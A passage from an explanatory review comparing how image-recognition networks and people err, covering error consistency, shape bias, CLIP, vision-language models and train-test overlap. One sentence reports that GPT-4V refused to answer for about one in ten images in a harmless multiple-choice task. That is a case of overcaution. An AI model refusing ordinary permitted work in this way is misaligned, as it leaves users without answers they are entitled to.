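Adversarial training had mixed effects. The five ResNet-50s trained this way differ in the size of the misleading changes to their training images. Networks trained with larger changes always had a higher shape bias. But these networks also became worse at handling random damage, and turning an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Overall, OOD accuracy fell from 0.545 with no misleading changes to 0.501 with the largest. This counts against the texture study's idea that a greater shape bias makes a network more robust.

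### The most accurate network and the most human-like one

Noisy Student had the highest OOD accuracy of all 52 networks, but its error consistency with people was 0.169, lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's 0.208 and about the same as AlexNet's 0.165. CLIP was less accurate, at 0.708, but had the highest error consistency, 0.281. Unlike the other networks, CLIP also learned from text, so its 400 million training images may not be the only reason for its high error consistency.

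Across all networks, average error consistency rose modestly with larger training sets, from 0.190 to 0.226. The gap between people and networks is much larger than this increase, at roughly 0.2 according to Klein and colleagues.

Noisy Student looks much more human-like on raw agreement, which isn't adjusted for matches that result from high accuracy alone. Its score of 0.764 was the highest, just ahead of CLIP's 0.758. In the benchmark's combined ranking for human-likeness, CLIP came first and Noisy Student 18th.

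However, error consistency can also be unfair to a very accurate network. Suppose people get 70% of the images in a set right and a network gets 95%. Even if people also miss every image that the network misses, the two still disagree on a quarter of the set, and kappa can't exceed 0.22. The limit would be 0.58 for a network with 85% accuracy and 1 for a network with 70%. As Klein and colleagues point out, a network may therefore score as less similar to people just because it is more accurate. Noisy Student's low score shows that it doesn't behave like a person on these images, but it is weak evidence that its errors are strange.

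Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the share of results that the network would have to copy from people, whatever its accuracy. The 2021 benchmark wasn't designed that way. Leaving out the conditions where a network's accuracy is far from people's wouldn't solve the problem, because each network would then be tested on a different set of images.

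### What the regressions separate

To estimate what each factor contributed, Geirhos and colleagues fitted two linear regressions to the 52 networks, one for OOD accuracy and one for error consistency. The candidate predictors were architecture (transformer or CNN), training set (ImageNet or a larger one), and training objective (supervised or self-supervised). The researchers added a predictor only if it significantly improved the fit.

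| | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training set | clear effect (p = 0.000000005) | clear effect (p = 0.00003) |
| Transformer rather than CNN | no main effect (p = 0.86) | some effect (p = 0.02) |
| Supervised or self-supervised | not in the final model | no main effect (p = 0.10) |
| Interaction | training-set size with design (p = 0.02) | training-set size with supervision (p = 0.006) |
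| Variation explained | 58% | 50% |

Training-set size was the only factor with a clear main effect on both measures. The interaction for accuracy seemed to arise because network design mattered only when data was limited. Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, transformers averaged 0.648 and CNNs 0.540. With larger training sets, transformers averaged 0.703 and CNNs 0.697.

The interaction for error consistency may depend on a single network. All eight of the clearly self-supervised networks were trained on ImageNet, so the researchers could estimate the interaction only if they also counted a network with a larger training set as self-supervised. That network was most likely CLIP.

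Geirhos and colleagues were disappointed that simply adding data did more than changing the networks' design, when cognitive science and neuroscience offer so many ideas for better designs. But they were also excited that some networks were making more human-like decisions on individual images. A later summary of the work is titled *The bittersweet lesson*.

The regressions can't show that the number of images caused the improvement. The networks came from many sources and were not trained as a matched set, and those trained on more images also differed in their labels and training methods. The analysis puts 14 million and 940 million images in the same category, so it can't show whether the benefit keeps growing within that range, and it leaves out model size. The small p-values also call for some caution because many of the 52 networks are closely related, such as the six in the BiT-M family.

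Some of the transformers may also be in the wrong group. Geirhos and colleagues took three of them from the software library pytorch-image-models and listed them as trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. According to *Recent Changes*, a log of updates to that library, its versions of ViT-B and ViT-L for this image size came from the official release. Google describes the matching ViT-B as trained first on the larger ImageNet collection of 14 million images and then on the standard 1.2 million. If the benchmark used these versions, ViT-B and probably ViT-L do not belong in the ImageNet group. That would leave only the smallest transformer, ViT-S, whose accuracy of 0.579 is not far above the CNN average of 0.540.

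### The same design with more images

Comparing networks of similar design removes some of these problems. The table shows such pairs from the benchmark, with the ViT training sets as Geirhos and colleagues list them.

| Network | What changed | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million to 940 million images (SWSL) | 0.559 → 0.677 | 0.208 → 0.211 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million to 14 million images (BiT-M) | 0.559 → 0.654 | 0.208 → 0.240 |
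| ResNeXt-101 | 1.2 million to 940 million images (SWSL), and a wider network | 0.594 → 0.698 | 0.182 → 0.237 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million to 14 million images | 0.658 → 0.669 | 0.223 → 0.209 |
| ViT-L | 1.2 million to 14 million images | 0.706 → 0.733 | 0.222 → 0.206 |
| SimCLR | four times the width, same images | 0.596 → 0.677 | 0.179 → 0.179 |
| ResNet | 18 to 152 layers, same images | 0.521 → 0.584 | 0.201 → 0.190 |
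| ResNet-50 | strongest adversarial training, same images | 0.545 → 0.501 | 0.178 → 0.240 |

With 940 million images, ResNet-50 gained almost 12 percentage points in accuracy, but its error consistency hardly changed. BiT-M, trained on 14 million images, had higher error consistency. The comparison shows that the number of images is a poor guide to how human-like a network's errors will be. It doesn't show that extra images do harm, because the two networks also differ in their labels and training methods, and BiT-M uses a slightly modified ResNet.

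ViT-L and ViT-B both became more accurate with 14 million images and lost some error consistency. But if the doubts about their training sets are justified, both versions of each network learned from the same images, and the differences must come from something else, such as the details of training.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where adversarial training raised error consistency by 0.062 while accuracy fell. The resulting network was trained only on ImageNet, yet its error consistency was about as high as that of the best SWSL network, which was trained on 940 million images. Networks can therefore reach higher error consistency without a larger training set.

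Differences of a few hundredths should be interpreted cautiously, however. The benchmark includes two ResNet-50s from different software collections, both trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, with error consistencies of 0.208 and 0.178. This 0.030 difference is ten times the change that came with 940 million images and about twice the loss in the ViTs. But the ranking as a whole is fairly stable. When Klein and colleagues resampled the benchmark's trials 10,000 times, the average rank correlation between the original and resampled orders was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. So the difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 is more reliable than the order of two networks with similar scores.

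The BiT-M family, with its fixed training set, allows a closer look at model size.

| Layers | Width | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | normal | 0.654 | 0.240 |
| 50 | three times | 0.679 | 0.228 |
| 101 | normal | 0.672 | 0.252 |
| 101 | three times | 0.682 | 0.204 |
| 152 | twice | 0.694 | 0.243 |
| 152 | four times | 0.688 | 0.233 |

At every depth, the wider network had lower error consistency. Going from 50 to 101 layers raised error consistency at normal width, but adding layers lowered it at triple width. The largest network was more accurate than the smallest but less human-like. Some of these differences may be noise, but error consistency certainly did not improve steadily with size. SimCLR and the ordinary ResNets also became more accurate as they grew, without a matching gain in error consistency.

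The benchmark's online leaderboard, *modelvshuman*, later added versions of ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters trained on 4 billion images. One version has an OOD accuracy of 0.837, slightly better than Noisy Student's, but isn't among the ten most human-like entries. Another has an error consistency of 0.281, the same as CLIP's in 2021, and isn't among the ten most accurate. So on this leaderboard, ViT-22B has no higher error consistency than CLIP, although it was trained on ten times as many images.

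### Five image sets and twelve

The average over 17 sets hides two opposite patterns. People were more accurate than the networks on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. On these sets, Geirhos and colleagues found that a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, the networks were more accurate than people, and those with higher accuracy did not make more human-like errors.

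On the sketches, most networks made very similar errors, whether they were CNNs or transformers and however they were trained. CLIP and some of the networks trained on far more images were exceptions. Geirhos and colleagues report that these were the first networks they had found whose errors agreed more with people's than with those of standard networks. SWSL came close to CLIP on the five sets without any training on text, which suggests that this kind of progress doesn't require language supervision.

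The division between the five test sets and the other twelve is weak evidence that large training sets teach networks to use shape as people do. All five remove fine texture or make it misleading, but photographs repainted in the style of a painting also have misleading texture, and they are among the twelve. The researchers also noticed the division only after looking at the results, so the experiment did not test it as a prediction.

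The limits on kappa explain part of the division. If people get 90% of a set right, kappa can't exceed 0.09 for a network with 30% accuracy, 0.29 for one with 60%, or 0.62 for one with 80%. So on the five sets, the maximum possible kappa rises as a network improves. On the twelve where networks are already ahead of people, it falls with further improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because a network whose errors were unrelated to people's would have a kappa near zero at any accuracy, and the better networks did share more errors with people on the five sets. But the limits make the near-perfect relationship between kappa and accuracy on those sets weaker evidence that better networks see more like people, and they make the lack of one on the twelve weaker evidence against it.

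Differences in difficulty can also hide patterns within a single set. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped the benchmark's images by how much each distortion harmed human accuracy. For every type and strength of distortion, they calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average accuracies on the distorted and undistorted images, each accuracy $p$ first converted to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for the undistorted images. A strongly negative value means that the distortion made recognition much harder. This puts blur and low contrast, for example, on the same scale. The scores fell into four groups, from images that people recognised about as well as undistorted ones to images that they could only guess at.

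Xu and colleagues ranked networks separately on the mildly and the severely distorted images, leaving out those that people could only guess at. They averaged error consistency with a measure of how often two observers give the same wrong answer, then divided the result by the agreement between people. CNNs were more human-like than vision transformers on mildly distorted images but less human-like on severely distorted ones, where the CNNs' error consistency was close to zero for blur and pixel noise. No network came near the agreement between people on either set of images.

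The transformers' advantage in the 2021 regression is therefore an average across conditions, and the ranking reverses between some of them. Xu and colleagues don't establish that design causes the difference, because the networks they compared also differ in training. Dividing by human agreement, as they do, also doesn't correct for differences in accuracy. A CNN that recognises almost nothing under strong blur must have a low kappa.

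### Do networks learn the same shortcuts?

Size and design have little influence on which images a network gets wrong. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different networks make such similar errors because of shortcuts in the training data. A shortcut is a rule, such as recognising an elephant by its skin alone, that works on the training images and similar test images but isn't the rule people intended. Two networks that learn from the same photographs can find the same shortcuts, even if one is a CNN and the other a transformer. A more flexible design doesn't prevent this, because a flexible network can learn the shortcuts too.

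This idea leads to two predictions, which the researchers tested on the five image sets that each apply a single change. If data matters most, two different designs trained on the same images should agree more than two copies of one design trained on different images. The researchers compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with VGG-16, another CNN trained on ImageNet, and with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted version of the same photographs.

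The other prediction is that networks flexible enough to learn the same shortcuts should agree, while a network that can't learn them should differ. To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S and the BagNet that uses patches of only 9 by 9 pixels. The table gives the error consistency between ResNet-50 and each of the four networks.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
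|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| A second ResNet-50, which learned from repainted images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five sets. On average, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.66 with VGG-16 but only 0.31 with another ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, and 0.53 with ViT-S but only 0.28 with the BagNet. However, changing the training images made little difference on silhouettes, and the BagNet agreed with ResNet-50 almost as much as ViT-S did on cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge both results, and say the second may mean that the BagNet is still flexible enough to learn a similar rule, or that the hypothesis is wrong.

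Differences in accuracy also complicate these comparisons. One ResNet-50 was trained on repainted images, the same kind of picture that one of the tests uses, so it should be far more accurate there than the ordinary version. That alone would limit how much their errors can agree, so the 0.09 for repainted photographs probably exaggerates the difference between what the two networks learned. The BagNet has the opposite problem, as it is likely to recognise few silhouettes because it can't connect distant parts of an outline.

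Still, the hypothesis fits the like-for-like comparisons better than the idea that more images simply make a network more human-like. The first test changed what the training images showed but not how many there were. If the hypothesis is right, a larger training set would bring a network's errors closer to people's only if the added images made the old shortcuts less useful. Testing this requires networks that differ in one factor at a time, which researchers have since begun to train.

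## 2021 to 2026: training with language

Of the 52 networks in the 2021 comparison, CLIP made the most human-like errors. It was also the only one that had learned from text, but text is only one of several possible causes, because CLIP also differed from an ordinary ImageNet network in its design, its training objective, and the number and kind of its images. Text might have helped because people writing captions mention what they think matters in a picture, which is more often the elephant than the texture of its skin. Learning from captions might therefore push a network towards the features people care about.

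### How CLIP learns

CLIP consists of two networks trained together, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ images with their texts. The image encoder turns each image into a vector $u_i$, and the text encoder turns each text into a vector $v_j$ with the same number of entries. The software scales each vector to length 1, so the dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are nearly perpendicular.

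It then calculates this product for all $N \times N$ combinations of image and text, although only $N$ of them are real pairs. For each image, the real text competes with the other $N-1$ texts in the batch, and the image's contribution to the training error is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a picture of a duck has a similarity of 0.4 to its own text and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. The number $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.84 and the error is 0.17. Training can reduce the error by moving the duck picture closer to its own text or further from the others. A second term measures the same kind of error for each text, compared against the images in the batch. Training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two terms.

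This objective doesn't use a fixed list of classes, so CLIP can later choose among any set of names without further training. Users normally put each name into a template such as "a photo of a duck", because texts on the web are rarely single words.

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, who built CLIP, reported that its accuracy also held up unusually well on images from new sources. Most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 percentage points between the original ImageNet test and ImageNetV2, its newly collected counterpart. CLIP models lose only about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). CLIP also has high effective robustness on sketches, artistic renditions and household objects in odd positions. Radford and colleagues found that neither the design nor the size of their CLIP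 models affected this robustness.

Further training can undo the advantage. Earlier work that Fang and colleagues cite found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues training on a narrower dataset. Shape bias can fall too. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) measured a shape bias of 59.8% for a large CLIP transformer and 32.1% for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two versions named either the shape or the texture on about the same share of the cue-conflict images (84% and 83%). Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs and labels can therefore make a network rely mostly on texture, even after it has learned from hundreds of millions of texts.

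### Three explanations tested in 2021

Geirhos and colleagues first asked whether the amount of training data explained why CLIP's errors were more human-like. Noisy Student had learned from a comparable number of images and the two SWSL networks from more than twice as many, but the errors of all three were less human-like than CLIP's. A large number of images is therefore not enough to make a network's errors as human-like as CLIP's. They caution that the labels also differed, since Noisy Student's came from another network and CLIP's texts came from the web.

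The researchers also tested whether better labels explained CLIP's performance. About 6% of ImageNet's test images are mislabeled, and similar errors in the training images might hold ordinary networks back. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images, then trained two new ResNet-50s from scratch, one on only CLIP's best answer for each image and the other on CLIP's full set of probabilities, which also show that a picture of a lemur looks a little like a cat. Neither network was clearly more robust or more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50.

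This experiment is a weaker test of better labels than it seems. The two networks scored 63.5% and 64.6% against ImageNet's original labels, whereas a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scores about 76%. CLIP's labels probably differed from the originals far more often than mistakes in the originals would explain, so they may well have been worse overall. They also sorted the pictures into the same 1,000 classes, which leaves out most of what a caption might add. The experiment does show that a network can learn CLIP's labels for ImageNet photographs without acquiring CLIP's robustness. That fits the idea that networks pick up shortcuts from their training images, because the images here stayed the same.

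The remaining possible explanation was the training objective. OpenAI had also released a CLIP model whose image encoder was a modified ResNet-50, and Geirhos and colleagues tested it on the benchmark. Its results were "astonishingly poor", except on high-pass filtered images. They concluded that neither the objective nor the transformer design alone explains CLIP's scores, and that the two interact.

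The ResNet version of CLIP was not human-like, even though OpenAI trained it on the same 400 million image-text pairs, which suggests that text and data are not enough to make a network human-like. Gavrikov and colleagues also measured a shape bias of 19.7% in a CLIP ResNet-50, slightly below the 22.3% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so language supervision and 400 million images together did not increase the ResNet's preference for shape. A large CLIP transformer reached 61.0%, compared with 45.4% for a transformer trained on ImageNet's larger collection of 14 million images, but the two transformers differ in size, so the text may not account for the whole difference.

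This appears to contradict Radford and colleagues, who found that the model's design made no difference to CLIP's robustness, but the two tests differ. Radford and colleagues measured effective robustness on photographs, sketches and artworks, while the model-vs-human benchmark measures plain accuracy, mostly on artificial distortions. A CLIP ResNet can therefore do well on photographs from a new source and still fail on noisy or blurred images.

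### The same images with and without captions

None of these experiments compared networks trained on the same images with and without text, which Fang and colleagues set out to do. They considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, their distribution (what kinds of images occur, and how often), the training text, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive objective.

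First they needed a dataset with both class labels and natural captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, which still held the photographers' own titles, descriptions and tags. The researchers started with the web addresses of 14.2 million ImageNet images and kept those that came from Flickr and were in the contest's 1,000-class training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs with their original text. One photograph labelled "payphone", for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The class name appears in the text for 94% of the images.

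Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs in several ways. All the networks in the table learned from the same pictures.

| What accompanied each image | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Title, description and tags | 31.5% |
| A template sentence with the class name, then the title, description and tags | 34.7% |
| Only the template sentence | 50.5% |
| Only the class label | 48.7% |

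The real captions made ImageNet's classes harder to learn, probably because they contain so much besides the name of the object. Training with the template sentence alone worked about as well as training with ordinary labels. This makes sense because when every caption is "a photo of a" followed by the class name, picking the right caption is nearly the same task as picking the right class. The results were also close on the whole of ImageNet, where a CLIP-type network trained with templates reached 76.6% and an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 77%.

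These accuracies alone don't measure how robust the networks are. On most of the new test sets, the networks trained with captions had about the same effective robustness as those trained with labels, and both had far less than OpenAI's CLIP.

Half a million captions may be too few for a network to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an untrained image encoder and OpenAI's text encoder, which had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This raised accuracy, whether or not the text encoder continued to train, but didn't raise effective robustness.

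The second experiment went in the opposite direction, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robustness. YFCC-15M contains nearly 15 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. A transformer trained on it with CLIP's objective reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. For comparison, the researchers took a transformer that had learned from the same images without any text, using SimCLR's method of matching altered copies of an image. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. If a caption mentioned a church and no other class, they labeled the image "church". If it mentioned no class or several, they dropped the image.

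Only 1.7 million images, or 11%, received a label this way, and the labels were unevenly spread, with 280,351 images in one class and a single image in another. After further training on these labels, the network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted sets, and its effective robustness was close to CLIP's. Both networks were more robust for their accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet. The network became robust without a text encoder, though its training still relied on language because the labels came from captions.

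Two of the other possible causes, contrastive training and the prompts, also failed to explain the robustness. Contrastive networks trained on ImageNet without text, including a later version of SimCLR, had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests of prompts with different templates, synonyms and random words around the class name. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and they did no better than mixing random guesses into a good classifier's answers. Such mixing shrinks the drop in accuracy on new images because random guesses are no less accurate on them.

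Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because of the distribution of its training images. They think language helps indirectly, by letting researchers use a much more varied collection of web images without giving each one a consistent class label.

The experiments support the first part of this conclusion well, because adding captions did not improve robustness when the images stayed the same, but changing the images did. They can't show that the variety of the images was the cause, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in many respects and the researchers did not measure variety or change it on its own. The researchers also didn't vary the number of images in these experiments. To exclude it as a cause, they relied on earlier studies, including the experiments by Taori and colleagues with parts of ImageNet, and applying those results to 400 million images is an extrapolation.

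Fang and colleagues collected no human answers. Their result explains why CLIP stays accurate on images from new sources, but CLIP's unusually high error consistency with people could have a different cause. Noisy Student shows that a network can be very accurate on OOD images without making human-like errors.

### When the question changes the answer

CLIP can only compare an image with text it is given. Newer vision-language models can generate answers to questions about an image. Most use an image encoder from a CLIP-type network, usually unchanged, and pass its output through a small connecting network to a large language model, which produces the text. The visual biases of such a system might come from the encoder or from the language model.

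Gavrikov and colleagues tested 23 of these systems on the cue-conflict images, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and OpenAI's GPT-4V. In one task, the system chose from the 16 categories, listed as options A to P. In the other, it described the image briefly, and software matched the description to the category closest in meaning. Four systems didn't follow the instructions for the first task, which left 19.

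Across the same 19 systems, the average shape bias was 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for descriptions. Both averages are far above the 22% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and far below the human 96%. Individual scores ranged widely, and some depended on how the researchers treated unhelpful answers. GPT-4V had a shape bias of 53.6% for descriptions, but 60% of its descriptions mentioned none of the 16 categories. Excluding those descriptions raised its shape bias to 62.9%. In the multiple-choice task, it refused to answer for about one in ten images.

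The researchers emphasise that most of the systems had a higher shape bias than a widely used CLIP encoder, which scored 60%. Comparing each system with its own encoder is more informative, and they did this for eleven systems. Five had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and averaged almost exactly zero. Only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. Adding a language model therefore changed the shape bias of particular systems but did not make them more shape-biased as a group. Most of the preference for shape was already in the encoder.

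Each system's answers were also close to its encoder's. On the cue-conflict images, error consistency (kappa) between system and encoder ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. At the accuracies of the pair with the highest value, a kappa of 0.79 means that the system and its encoder were both right or both wrong on about 89% of the images. Gavrikov and colleagues take this value to mean that at least 20% of decisions differ, but kappa is not a share of decisions.

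Making the systems larger had no consistent effect. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters in their language models, had shape biases of 59.2%, 57.2% and 56.0% in the multiple-choice task. Among the encoders, a CLIP-type network with 5 billion parameters had a shape bias of 65.6%, while a related one with 8 billion had a shape bias of 58.3% and slightly higher accuracy. These comparisons don't fully isolate size, but they provide no evidence that a larger language model or encoder brings shape bias closer to the human level.

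The wording of the question did affect shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with an instruction to identify the primary shape or the primary texture in the image. They also had a second language model write new prompts repeatedly, each time giving it the shape bias and accuracy its last prompt had produced. These methods moved the shape bias of one system, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, while its accuracy hardly changed. The neutral question gave 68%, so the prompts shifted the system much further towards texture than towards shape. The automatic search used the same images as the reported results, which may exaggerate the range somewhat.

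They found a similar but smaller effect with images that combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. With the neutral question, InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the object shown in coarse structure in 34.5% of the cases where it chose one of the two. The best prompt raised this to 38.6%.

A preference for shape or texture that changes with the wording can't be a fixed property of how a network represents a picture. The image encoder in these systems receives only the picture, so its output is the same whatever the instruction. When the answer for an image changed, that output must have contained enough information about both shape and texture to support either answer. The choice between them came later, when the language model combined the picture with the question.

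Experiments that changed the picture instead of the question support this interpretation. When Gavrikov and colleagues added random noise, which damages texture more than shape, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 rose to 91.7%. Up to a point, adding noise led systems to name the correct shape on more images. For those additional images, information about the shape must already have been available before the noise was added, but the texture had overridden it.

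People's choices also depend on instructions. In the texture study's control experiment, telling participants to ignore the shape lowered their shape bias from 96% to about 70%. As with InternVL-Chat 1.1, the change was only partial. The instruction changed what participants reported, which is no reason to think it changed how their eyes or visual memory worked.

A system's 62% shape bias and people's 96% measure what each names by default. The difference in behaviour is still real, because an ordinary user will usually get the default. But it is weak evidence about whether the system and a person extract the same information from the image. Even if a prompt raised a system's shape bias to 96%, the system could still use quite different contours from those people use.

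Gavrikov and colleagues found that the errors of vision-language models resembled people's more than those of ImageNet-trained networks did. But error consistency (kappa) on these images depends partly on how often a system names the shape, so it too can change with the prompt.

### Mild and severe distortions

The cue-conflict images are one of the benchmark's 17 sets. Xu and colleagues used 14 of the sets to compare mildly and severely distorted images, and also included vision-language models in the comparison. They used Glass's delta to measure how much a distortion reduces human accuracy, first converting each accuracy $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ because people's scores on undistorted images are bunched near 100%.

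On undistorted images, the converted human scores had a mean of 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If people recognise 80% of the pictures at some level of blur, the converted score is 1.39 and delta is (1.39 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −2.7. If they recognise half, delta is about −7.6.

A statistical clustering method produced the four difficulty groups and determined their number from the data. From easiest to hardest, Xu and colleagues call them reference, near-OOD (mildly distorted images), far-OOD (severely distorted images) and extreme-OOD. The far-OOD group is the least clear-cut because few distortion levels fall in that range.

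For each type and strength of distortion, the researchers recorded which wrong categories people chose for each true category. These patterns of confusion were more alike among distortions of similar difficulty than among different strengths of the same distortion. The difference between groups was 0.60 standard deviations when they grouped the conditions by difficulty and 0.16 when they grouped them by type. A benchmark average over all strengths of blur therefore mixes conditions in which people make different kinds of mistakes.

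Xu and colleagues compared these mistakes with a network's by combining error consistency with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer. It uses only the images that both observers got wrong and corrects for chance. If a person and a network both fail on 40 images and choose the same wrong category for 16 of them, where chance would give 4, the agreement is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.33.

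The two measures can diverge. At very low contrast, people agreed closely on which pictures they could recognise but hardly at all on the wrong answers. On mildly distorted images, people often made the same mistake, presumably because the distortion made a picture look like something else in particular. When the distortion was more severe, they relied more on individual guesses.

The researchers tested 31 networks: 13 CNNs, nine that they class as vision transformers (though one, EfficientNet, is a CNN), and nine vision-language models. The vision-language models were several versions of CLIP and one network called BLIP, whose training included captions written by software. The reversal between CNNs and transformers did not extend to the vision-language models, which were more human-like than the transformers on mildly distorted images and more human-like than the CNNs on severely distorted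 ones.

The vision-language models led on average partly because they did well throughout, while each of the other groups did badly somewhere. On severe distortions, they did about as well as the transformers. Results also varied with model design. Like ordinary CNNs, CLIP models with a CNN image encoder were more human-like on mild distortions than on severe ones. BLIP was the most stable across the two. Under strong blur, the vision-language models had exceptionally high error consistency with people, though their lead over the CNNs there partly reflects higher accuracy.

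On some mildly distorted images, several networks approached but did not reach the level of agreement about wrong answers (error consistency) found between people. One person's success or failure in recognising a picture predicted another person's better than any network's answer did.

Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge gained from language may guide vision-language models towards human-like confusions, but their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the difference comes from the training images. All the CNNs and most of the transformers learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, while OpenAI's CLIP models learned from 400 million images and the study's other CLIP models from a collection of about 2 billion. The results from ImageNet-Captions suggest that the images matter more than the text, at least for robustness. Differences in training images also complicate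 claims that language makes networks better at predicting brain responses or human similarity judgements.

Most of the networks in the study also date from before 2024. The CNNs include designs from 2014, and BLIP and CLIP are several years old. Gavrikov and colleagues tested more recent systems, but the commercial ones, such as GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, have long had successors. Neither set of results can be applied to the multimodal assistants of 2026, which differ in encoders, training data and size.

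## 2022 to 2025: generalisation, or training data that already contains the test conditions?

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but did not identify which property of those images was responsible. The reason may be that they include the kinds of image used in the tests. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so a network trained on it has learned from few pencil sketches. The web is full of sketches, clip art, grey scans and blurred snapshots, and a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably learned from many of each.

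If so, the same test measures different things in different networks. An ImageNet network's accuracy on sketches shows how well what it learned from photographs carries over to drawings, whereas CLIP's accuracy may only show that it learned to recognise drawings from other drawings. We therefore learn little about which network generalises better by comparing the two. Effective robustness has the same weakness, because a network can rise above the curve for ImageNet-trained networks just by being trained on the kind of image in the test.

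### Removing the closest matches

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) looked for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. One of the test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04% of them.

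To measure looser resemblance, they passed pairs of images through a trained CLIP network and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. Accuracy was up to 69% on sketches with an almost identical match in LAION-400M, and 35% on sketches whose closest match had a similarity of only 0.38. But sketches without close matches may be harder because they are unusual, so the researchers also removed the matches and retrained CLIP.

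For a test image $t_i$ and a training set $D$, the similarity of the closest match is

$$s_i(D) = \max_{x\in D} s(t_i, x)$$

The researchers calculated this value for every test sketch using ImageNet's training images. They then deleted every web image $x$ for which $s(t_i,x)$ was higher than $s_i(\text{ImageNet})$ for any sketch, so no remaining image was more similar to a sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet image. For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they would delete every web image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch.

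The study started with a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's photographs. Removing the 8.3 million images that most closely matched the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach only about 14%. The closest matches therefore explain about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point lead over such a network.

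The same study gives a reason to doubt that the number of images matters much in itself. The researchers also removed the web images least similar to six ImageNet tests, keeping 100 million. CLIP trained on these did about as well as CLIP trained on 200 million. But they chose the images with the tests in mind, so the half they removed may well be useful for other tasks.

This method removes a sketch of a dog from the training set if the test contains a similar one, but leaves in sketches of other animals and objects. The researchers pointed this out. Removing every drawing would require a classifier that recognises drawings, and they were unsure which images it should count, since a photograph can also contain a drawing, such as a tattoo.

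### Removing the drawings

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 random web images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics with fine texture counted as natural, while sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages and images that mainly showed text were ambiguous.

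They used separate classifiers for natural images and renditions, and kept only images for which the classifier was very confident. They set the threshold so that 98% of the selected images were classified correctly, judged against human labels. This discarded many usable images, since the classifier for natural images identified only 41% of the natural images in the validation sample. The two resulting training sets were LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.

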